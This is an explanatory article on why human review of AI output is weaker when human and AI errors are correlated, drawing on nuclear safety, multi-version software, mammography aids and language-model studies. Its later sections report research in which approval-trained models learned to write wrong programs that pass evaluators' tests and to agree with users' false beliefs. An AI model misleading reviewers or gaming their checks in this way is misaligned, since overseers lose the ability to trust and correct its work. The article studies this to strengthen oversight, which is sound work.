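# Correlated errors between humans and AI assistants, and what a human check is worth as a safety layer

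## What a human check is supposed to add

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential work often have a person, the reviewer, check the system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks again at a scan that software has marked, or a programmer reads code that a language model wrote. An AI error that the reviewer also misses is an escape. In safety engineering terms, the reviewer is a layer, one of several checks or barriers that an error must pass before it does harm.

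The usual way to estimate what the reviewer adds is to multiply the AI's failure rate by the person's. This is correct only if their failures are independent, meaning that knowing the AI has failed gives no information about whether the reviewer will fail. Engineers have worried about this condition for decades, and some of them examined it early on for people working with software. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) treated a person reading X-ray films and the computer tool assisting that person as one system, and modelled how its reliability changes when the two tend to fail on the same films.

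### Layered safety

Defence in depth means stacking several protections, none of which has to be perfect. The nuclear industry has the most developed version. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels, each of which takes over when the one before it fails. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation; control and surveillance systems catch the abnormalities that still occur; safety systems handle the accidents that designers foresaw; further measures limit a severe accident; and emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any radioactive release. The IAEA was still publishing addenda to the 1996 document in 2024.

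The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" of the scheme but acknowledged threats to it. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to cope with it, so designers put physical distance between redundant safety systems. The group accepted that independent levels may not be feasible for a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel. For these, it advised adding other precautions through the choice of materials, periodic inspection and wider safety margins.

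Engineers call the failure of two or more layers through one shared cause a common-cause failure. The standard modern example is the 2011 accident at Fukushima. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, the plant's engineered systems held up remarkably well, even far beyond the conditions their designers had assumed, but the tsunami was a common cause that overwhelmed the layered defences. People can be a common cause too. The IAEA's *Implementation of defence in depth for next generation light water reactors* (1997) lists human failure among the things that can damage several levels of defence at once, because people work on all of them.

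Outside the nuclear industry, most people know defence in depth through the Swiss cheese model in Reason (2000), *Human error*, a short article for doctors. It compares each layer of protection to a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move about. The layers include alarms and automatic shutdowns as well as surgeons, pilots and control room operators. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices "momentarily line up" and a hazard passes through them all. The protection therefore comes from layers failing at different times and in different places, and a second slice with holes in the same positions as the first adds none.

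The Swiss cheese picture does not show how often the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the common reading, in which the holes open and close at random and align by chance. Reason's own article does not fit that reading well. He wrote that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. He also traced many holes to decisions made far upstream, which leave workers short of time or staff, or give them alarms they cannot trust. One such decision could plausibly weaken several slices at once. Flight Safety Australia quotes Reason's later caution that the model offers no detailed theory of how the parts of a complex system "interact and depend on each other".

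Writers on AI safety have adopted defence in depth with independence as part of its definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise recommends layers that are both independent and redundant. Independence is a sound goal, but a developer who adds a reviewer to an AI system and calls the result defence in depth has assumed it, when it is the property that most needs to be shown. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate how much it matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the ten add nothing.

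### One AI, one reviewer

Suppose an AI system drafts documents, and 2% of the drafts contain an error. A human reviewer reads every draft and misses 10% of errors. Out of 10,000 drafts, 200 are wrong. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the AI's errors, the reviewer misses 20 of those 200. The escape rate, or the share of drafts with an error the reviewer missed, is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, a tenth of the rate without review.

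Now suppose that the reviewer misses every error the AI makes. All 200 wrong drafts get through and escapes stay at 2%, as if nobody had looked. This can happen even if the reviewer is careful. The 10% figure may come from a test in which an examiner planted ordinary errors, such as typos, and the reviewer may catch nine in ten of those. If the AI's errors are all plausible statements that the reviewer also believes, the test doesn't show how many of them the reviewer will catch.

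| Share of the AI's errors that the reviewer misses | Escapes in 10,000 drafts | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independence) | 20 | 0.2% |
| 25% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 1% |
| 100% | 200 | 2% |

The AI and its 2% error rate are the same in every row. Only the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors changes, and few organisations will have measured that rate. It could also be lower than 10%, if the AI's typical mistakes happen to be ones that people find glaring. (The example leaves out correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly changes, which are a cost of their own.)

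Hospitals have used this arithmetic for years, often having a second nurse or pharmacist check a high-risk medicine that the first has prepared. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), cites studies in which the second person caught up to 95% of errors, and concludes that a 10% error rate can fall to 0.5%. It also lists much weaker results, including a simulation in which a second nurse working from a checklist caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors, and 80% when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. At a 15% detection rate, a 10% error rate falls only to 8.5%. The miss rate therefore depends on the reviewer, the procedure and the kind of error, and a figure borrowed from another setting may be badly wrong. *Double checking medicines* (2008) reported that health workers considered double checking an effective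 defence, but that its outcomes had not been tested.

The same multiplication now appears in work on AI. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, imagines a researcher who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%, then multiplies their miss rates (20% and 30%) to get a joint failure rate of 6%. That figure doesn't allow for correlated errors, such as when people defer to a wrong AI output, though Radpour calls these the most dangerous case. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of successive attack detectors, and explicitly assumes that they miss independently once an attack is under way.

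### Separate people and separate failures

People often defend a reviewer's independence by saying that the reviewer works in another department, reports to another manager and had no part in building the AI. Engineering standards encourage this reasoning. For example, IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software and systems, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer.

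Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that such separation is a proxy for the checker failing on different cases from the maker. Two companies can be separate in all three of the standard's senses and still license the same AI model, and so share its blind spots. Statistical independence concerns which cases go wrong and is a property of a pair, so a reviewer may fail independently of one AI system but tend to fail on the same cases as another. The difference between the true escape rate and the product of the two individual failure rates is exactly the covariance of the failures.

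Organisational separation still has some value. A reviewer whose manager wants the product shipped has a reason to approve it, and moving the reviewer to another department removes that reason. Ghanem accepts that the standard's criteria remain useful for human reviewers, and expects a person and a model to share fewer failures than two models do, because they learn in different ways from different material. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many failures a person and a model share. Ghanem treats that as something to measure, and adds that the way an organisation arranges the review can easily destroy any independence that existed at the start.

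### Four routes to dependence

Shared difficulty and shared misconceptions can lead the reviewer and the AI to fail on the same cases even when they never interact. Some cases, such as a faint tumour in dense tissue or a contract clause with two defensible readings, are hard for anyone. An AI system is more likely to get such a case wrong, and a person is more likely to miss the mistake. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so a model's answer can contain a common false belief that the reviewer shares. ISMP draws a related distinction for medicines. A second nurse will rarely repeat the first nurse's slip in a calculation, but a confusing label that misled the first nurse can also mislead the second.

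A human and an AI can also make the same error because they rely on the same inputs. Suppose a clerk enters a patient's weight as 80 kilograms when it is 60. The AI calculates a dose from the record, and the reviewer recalculates it from the same record and gets the same answer. Both calculations are correct, but the dose is wrong. More skill or care in the calculation would not have helped the reviewer, who needed another source for the weight. The same problem arises when one AI system checks another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that AI agents built on different models still typically share a source of evidence, and it does not assume that they fail independently.

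The third route is the influence of the AI's answer on the reviewer. Anchoring is the pull of a first answer or number on the judgement that follows it. Someone who has just read "£40,000" will tend to give an estimate closer to £40,000 than someone who has seen no figure, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook what the automation did not flag, despite contrary evidence. Human colleagues influence each other in much the same way. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that this is 5 units of insulin, so the colleague expects to see 5 units. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* calls this "primed" checking, and reports that most studies of double checking did not separate it from the independent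 kind.

Finally, the AI may control what evidence the reviewer sees. An assistant may summarise a long file, quote the passages it relied on, or decide which cases a person should look at. If the summary leaves out the one fact that contradicts the AI's conclusion, a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot find the error. This problem is separate from anchoring because it affects even a reviewer who isn't swayed by the AI's suggestions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises an AI but can't, in practice, judge independently. Its proposed remedies include access to the primary evidence and a guaranteed minimum of effort for reviewing safety-critical decisions.

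The routes can combine. A reviewer facing a hard case may turn to the AI's explanation for help, and that explanation may rest on the same faulty record that caused the error.

### Keeping the person in charge

In a human-centred design, the AI only recommends and a person decides, such as a doctor who signs the diagnosis or a caseworker who grants or refuses the claim. European law encourages this. Ghanem reports that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and to intervene or halt them. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name.

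Some reasons to want a person in charge have nothing to do with error rates. Someone has to answer for the decision, and someone has to be able to stop the system. A safety argument, though, depends on the person catching mistakes. It usually starts with an AI that errs too often to be used on its own, and relies on the human check to bring the error rate down far enough. In the example above, the entire reduction from 2% to 0.2% depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer tends to fail on the same cases as the AI, most of that reduction is lost, even though the design looks the same on paper.

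Some specialists have begun to object to arguments of this kind. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned doctors against relying too heavily on human watchfulness to make medical AI safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's safety case for its AI, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. One of the outside assessors' counter-arguments was "unjustified reliance on human oversight", based partly on weaknesses the company had identified itself. The assessors found that the safety case did not specify what the oversight consisted of in practice. They also found its comparison of AI systems with human employees weak, because AI systems work faster and at larger scale, their failures are more correlated, and they may produce more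 output than people can realistically review.

These objections are reasons to doubt that multiplying the two failure rates gives the correct combined rate, but they do not provide a replacement figure. Nuclear risk analysts faced a similar problem with human operators, and they use a scale to grade how strongly one failure depends on the one before it. For an AI system and its reviewer, an organisation needs to know what share of the AI's errors the reviewer misses under real working conditions, and how to reduce that share.

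## The mathematics of failing together

The 0.2% escape rate in the drafting example came from multiplying two averages, the AI's 2% error rate and the reviewer's 10% miss rate. Averages hide the differences between drafts. Suppose half the drafts are routine letters and half are technical reports. The AI makes an error in 1% of the letters and 3% of the reports, and the reviewer would miss 2% of the errors in letters and 18% of those in reports. The averages are still 2% and 10%. But the escape rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% for letters and 0.03 × 0.18 = 0.54% for reports, or 0.28% overall. That is 40% higher than the 0.2% estimate, even though the AI and the reviewer didn't influence each other.

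### Covariance and the coincident-failure ratio

The same calculation works for any mixture of cases. Let a(x) be the probability that the AI makes an error on case x, and h(x) the probability that the reviewer would miss an error there. Assume conditional independence, so that on any given case the AI's failure does not change the reviewer's chance of failing. Both then fail on case x with probability a(x) × h(x), and the escape rate is the average of this product over all cases, weighted by how often each one comes up. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

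P(both fail) = E[a(x)] × E[h(x)] + Cov(a(x), h(x))

where E stands for the average over cases. The first term is the usual multiplication (0.2% in the example) and the covariance is the correction (0.08 percentage points). The correction is positive when the AI and the reviewer tend to struggle with the same cases. It can also be negative. If the reviewer missed 18% of errors in letters and only 2% in reports, the averages would not change but the escape rate would fall to 0.12%.

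If the reviewer sees the AI's answer, the two failures may no longer be conditionally independent, because a wrong answer can make the reviewer more likely to err on the same case. The formula then gains another term, the average within-case covariance between the two failures. Shared difficulty contributes to the escape rate through Cov(a(x), h(x)), and the AI's influence on the reviewer contributes through the added term, so two organisations could measure the same escape rate for different reasons.

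The coincident-failure ratio is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. It is 1.4 when the reviewer struggles with the same reports as the AI, and 0.6 when the reviewer has the opposite strengths. Ghanem points out that the ratio also equals the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors planted without reference to the AI. A reviewer who misses 25% of the AI's errors but 10% of planted ones has a ratio of 2.5.

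The ratio is easy to misread because it has a ceiling that depends on the failure rates. Two layers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the larger failure rate. With rates of 2% and 10%, the ceiling is 10. If the reviewer misses 30% of errors, the ceiling is only 3.3, and a ratio of 3 would mean the review is nearly worthless. For two layers that each fail once in a thousand cases, a ratio of 3 would be a minor correction.

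### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Software engineers worked out much of this mathematics in the 1980s for a different purpose. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a vote selects the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that writing the versions separately does not guarantee that they fail independently, contrary to what the method's advocates had hoped.

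They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write. For any input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)]² + Var(θ(x))

The variance is the covariance of the difficulty with itself, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and used coins to illustrate the effect of varying difficulty. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

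The gap of 0.01 is small only because the two conditions are so alike. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every failure falls on 1% of inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. A second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures. The average failure rate reveals little about this dependence, which comes from how much the difficulty varies between inputs.

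Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the reasoning with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps. If one pump fails to start, an engineer should suspect that conditions are stressful for all pumps of that type, and so think the other more likely than usual to fail. The first failure is evidence about the conditions both pumps face, not a cause of the second. In the invented software example, learning that one program has failed raises the other's chance of failure from 0.58% to 64%. An AI error is likewise evidence about the conditions the human reviewer faces, and the reviewer's average miss rate does not account for it.

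Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they assumed a distribution in which most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Under that assumption, five versions with majority voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, compared with more than a hundred thousand if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions instead of five. On any input that most programmers get wrong, extra versions make the majority more likely to be wrong. A panel of reviewers who share a misconception would have the same problem.

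The variance formula applies to two draws from one population, so it doesn't directly cover a person paired with an AI. Ghanem gives a condition under which the conclusion still holds. If both failure rates depend on a single underlying difficulty, and neither ever falls as that difficulty rises, their covariance cannot be negative. It is zero only in special cases, such as when one of the two fails equally often on everything. Whether people and AI systems find the same things difficult is an empirical question.

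### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence in software, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

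The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight did. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51, far above the 2.33 required. That statistic implies that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126 inputs, a tenth of the number observed.

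Some pairs were far more dependent than others. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed, so using it as a backup would not have prevented any of those failures. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Version 22, the least reliable program, shared 15 failures with version 6, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Nobody could have predicted this difference from how the programmers had worked. Version 8 came from Virginia and version 20 from Irvine, and their programmers had presumably never met.

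The faults suggest why this happened. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem may be harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions behind. If testing does this, it would make each program more reliable but the remaining failures more correlated.

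The experiment was limited to one application and short programs (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of 241 results differed from the reference, so programs that failed together did not always give the same wrong answer. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs with majority voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. The data therefore don't show that redundancy is useless, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that it is. The general finding has held up in other experiments, and Ghanem reports that two 2026 preprints describe repeats of the work with AI coding agents, which again found substantial shared failure.

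### Choosing checkers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, relaxed this assumption by letting the developer impose a different method on each team, such as another programming language or another way of testing. Engineers call this forced diversity. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that two programs both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two functions. The same formula applies to an AI and a reviewer. Because the functions differ, the covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

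In practice, this is a reason to look for diversity, but not to assume its benefits. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their model to the Knight and Leveson data. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted the errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one". They saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They were more confident of a weaker claim, that if two methods are equally reliable and have different difficulty functions, a pair built from both should on average fail together less often than a pair built from one, even if the correlation is still positive.

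Equal reliability is an important condition, because a checker with different weaknesses may also be a worse checker. A reviewer who misses 10% of planted errors and has a coincident-failure ratio of 2.5 lets through 25% of the AI's errors. A second reviewer who misses 15% of planted errors but fails independently of the AI lets through only 15%, and is the better choice despite a worse test score. If the second reviewer missed 30%, the first would be the better choice. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about computer aids for radiologists. An algorithm that is especially good at finding the cancers that people overlook could be very useful even if it is much worse at finding most others.

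### A reader with a computer aid

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks or scores suspicious features on a medical image for a human reader. In the system that Strigini and colleagues modelled in 2003, the software marks places on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They considered only patients who have cancer. The machine fails if it leaves the cancer unmarked, and the reader fails if they don't recall the patient. Since the reader makes the final decision, a reader failure is a failure of the whole system.

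The designers intended the reader to examine the films alone, then look at the marks and reconsider. Strigini and colleagues first modelled that procedure as two detectors side by side, where the system notices a feature if either one does. They judged this unsuitable for several reasons. Some films are probably hard for both detectors, so their failures may be correlated. Nobody can observe separately whether a reader failed to notice a feature or noticed it and dismissed it. And nothing stops a reader from looking at the marks first, perhaps without realising that it matters. They therefore chose a model that allows the machine to affect the reader in any way at all:

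P(human fails) = P(human fails given machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails given machine fails) × P(machine fails)

The equation holds separately for each class x of similar cases. Strigini and colleagues define the coherence index t(x) as P(human fails given machine fails) minus P(human fails given machine succeeds). If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is. If it is 0, the reader does equally well either way. In terms of the index, the equation for a class becomes

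P(human fails) = P(human fails given machine succeeds) + t(x) × P(machine fails)

As long as the reader's habits stay the same, this is a straight line with slope t(x). Reducing the machine's failure rate moves the system down the line until the machine never fails. The reader's failure rate is then P(human fails given machine succeeds), and improving the machine cannot lower it any further.

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented values of a realistic order of magnitude. The table shows their "field" mix, which represents ordinary clinical use. They did not calculate how often both fail, but the joint figures and the two conditional rates for all cases together follow from their inputs by simple arithmetic.

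| | Easy cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Machine fails | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.104 |
| Reader fails, given machine fails | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.464 |
| Reader fails, given machine succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.157 |
| Reader fails | 0.143 | 0.605 | 0.189 |
| Both fail | 0.013 | 0.369 | 0.048 |

If the machine and the reader failed independently, their joint failure rate would be the product of their overall failure rates, 0.104 and 0.189, which is 0.020. The actual rate is 0.048, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 2.5. Out of 10,000 cancers, the machine leaves 1,040 unmarked. The reader would recall about 843 of those patients if the failures were independent, but recalls only 558 in the example.

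Part of the excess comes from the mix of cases. If the machine's output did not affect the reader within either class, but difficult cases were still difficult for both, the joint rate would be 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.605 = 0.034, a ratio of about 1.7. The rest comes from the effect of the machine's output on the reader within each class, and in this example the two parts are almost equal.

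The example also shows that improving the machine may help the reader only a little. A tenfold cut in the machine's failures on easy cases, which are 90% of the total, lowers the reader's failure rate only from 0.189 to 0.187, because t(x) for those cases is 0.04. The same cut on difficult cases, where t(x) is 0.50, lowers it to 0.171. Even with a perfect machine, the rate would be 0.166. Strigini and colleagues therefore advised developers to focus on the cases where the reader depends most on the machine, if those cases are reasonably common, instead of improving the machine's average performance.

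They expected the straight line to hold only for small changes, because readers who notice that the machine has improved may pay less attention, which would raise the floor. They thought this less likely in breast screening, where fewer than 1% of patients have cancer, so a reader may see too few of the machine's misses to notice a decline.

The mix of cases also matters when an organisation relies on a trial. Strigini and colleagues supposed a trial in which 20% of the cancers were difficult, compared with 10% in the field. With everything else equal, the reader's failure rate is 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The coincident-failure ratio is about 2.6 in the trial and hardly differs in the field, but the joint failure rate is 0.084 in the trial and 0.048 in the field. To apply a trial result to ordinary use, an organisation therefore needs the failure rates for each class of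 case and an estimate of how common each class will be.

Strigini and colleagues warn that a high coherence index does not necessarily mean that the machine strongly sways the reader. Correct marks may help readers a great deal, but the class may also contain easier cases on which both tend to succeed and harder ones on which both tend to fail. This second effect can be large. In their figures, ignoring the distinction between easy and difficult cases gives an index of 0.464 − 0.157 = 0.31. The indices for the two classes are 0.04 and 0.50, and their average, weighted by how common the cases are, is less than 0.09.

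The value of 0.50 for difficult cases could also be an illusion of this kind. Suppose the difficult cases consist of two equal groups, and the machine's marks never affect the reader in either. In the harder group, the machine fails on 80% of cases and the reader on 91.5%. In the other, the machine fails on 2% and the reader on 29.5%. Together, the groups would reproduce the 0.41, 0.90 and 0.40 in the table almost exactly. Hiding the marks until the reader had decided would then do nothing to prevent joint failures on difficult cases, even though the measurements might seem to support doing so. Strigini and colleagues thought that only a more detailed analysis could separate the two explanations, and that the trials needed for it might not be feasible.

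## Errors that people and language models share

A reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer can still fail on the same questions, because both find them difficult or share a misconception. Training is a third cause, because developers train most language models on human approval, which removes errors that people notice and tends to leave the ones they overlook.

### Items that are hard for both

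Suppose a bowl of soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, because it is not on the stove, but many people and language models answer that it gets warmer. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave two-choice questions like this to 142 people and 46 models. People averaged 71% correct. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their own mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

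The small open model gemma-4-12b, which scored 61%, made errors most like people's. Its performance correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), did better than people and tracked their responses less closely. The errors that a better model still makes may therefore look less like human ones.

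Dutch word puzzles show the same pattern. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with three human answers to each of 200 puzzles. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three human answers got right, but only 18% of those that all three got wrong. These figures imply that people missed 46% of all puzzles and about 52% of the ones this model missed, a coincident-failure ratio of only 1.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human answers got wrong. The researchers inspected those puzzles and found no single reason for its success.

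Other comparisons also find a partial overlap. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. That figure compares whole tasks, so it reveals little about which individual errors a reviewer would miss. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) finds that garden-path sentences remain hard for strong models as well as for people. These sentences, such as "The old man the boat", lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. On sentences with several nested clauses, the strong models do better than people.

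### Misconceptions and biases from human text

A reviewer who finds a case hard may feel unsure and look more closely, but one who holds a misconception gets no such warning. For example, many people believe that eating carrots greatly improves night vision. If a model has learned this from text that repeats it, a reviewer who believes it too will see no reason to check it.

The standard test for such errors is TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues published in 2022. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes it as 817 questions, each paired with a truthful answer and a false one that reflects a common misconception. *DISCO* (2025) cites a question about which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of the advertising slogan, but the correct reply is that no objective answer exists.

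Automated checkers can also fail on these errors. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* reports a test of a program trained on human labels to judge whether one text follows from another. On TruthfulQA, the program tended to score misconceptions above truthful answers. Its AUROC was 0.311, meaning that a randomly chosen truthful answer outscored a randomly chosen false one only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

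This may have more to do with style than belief. The truthful answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones. A classifier that used this difference scored 0.731 without checking any facts. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) therefore tries to rewrite such tests so that style no longer reveals the answer. TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence about current models, both because of this style difference and because the questions have been public for years and may be in the models' training data. But human reviewers respond to style too, and may accept a short, confident myth more easily than a careful correction.

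People and language models also share belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might accept the argument that all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, and therefore some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) traces research on this bias in people back to the 1980s and cites two 2024 studies that found it in language models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the bias in most of the later models it tested, which did better when logic agreed with intuition. It also found the models stronger on formal structure than on judging plausibility, which it describes as the opposite of the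 human tendency. A human reviewer may therefore be more prone to belief bias than the model.

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how a question is posed. Studdiford and Lupyan varied the format of their questions, whereas psychologists more often study the contrast between gains and losses. When told that the soup gets colder after Ali turns on the stove, people correctly infer that the soup was on the table. They often fail when told that the soup is on the table and asked what happens to it. Both people and models were highly accurate about where Ali must be if pushing on a wagon moves it, but systematically wrong about what happens when Ali pushes on the wagon while sitting in it. A reviewer who answers the question as it was put to the AI may therefore repeat the AI's error. Working backwards from the outcome might reveal the error, and an organisation could cheaply test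 whether it does.

### What training on human approval leaves behind

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Errors that raters notice lower the rating, so training makes them rarer, but it does not penalize errors that raters overlook.

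Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 glaring and 40 subtle, and a reviewer misses 10% of the glaring ones and 70% of the subtle ones. The reviewer misses 34 errors. Now suppose training removes 50 of the glaring errors and none of the subtle ones. The model makes half as many errors, but the reviewer still misses 29 of them. The reviewer's miss rate has risen from 34% to 58%, although the reviewer has not changed. An organisation that still assumed a 34% miss rate would expect the reviewer to miss only 17 errors. Knight and Leveson suspected that ordinary software testing has a similar effect.

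Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for an idealised version of this training. For any kind of answer to a given prompt,

change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where g is 1 for answers of that kind and 0 for others, r is the predicted rating, and β is how strongly the training favours high ratings. The covariance and the average are over the answers the model would have given before training. Errors that lower the rating have a negative covariance and become rarer. If raters can't distinguish an error from a correct answer, it earns the same rating as a correct answer, and training does nothing to remove it. If they prefer the error, it becomes more common.

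Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often human evaluators accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming questions that the model got wrong both times, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

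The programming result is the clearest example of selection. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model then produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program, which often failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, but their tests were too similar to those used in training to catch the errors.

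The passage results are harder to interpret because the evaluators also read the model's argument for its answer, and training made those arguments more persuasive. The models were also small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less, so the problem comes from training on human approval rather than from further training in general.

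Later work suggests that approval training still has side effects of this kind. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), this training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

For each question that contained a user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, which predict human ratings. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on questions where correction scored higher.

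One explanation the researchers offer is that raters reward support and politeness. Another is that raters sometimes share the user's misconception and so prefer the answer that repeats it. The researchers did not test this second explanation, but if it is right, a common false belief can enter a model through both its training text and the ratings. The finding also matters when the reviewer is the person who asked the question, because the AI may repeat a mistaken belief contained in the request. The reviewer will then be checking the answer against the same belief.

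### People and models on the same safety tasks

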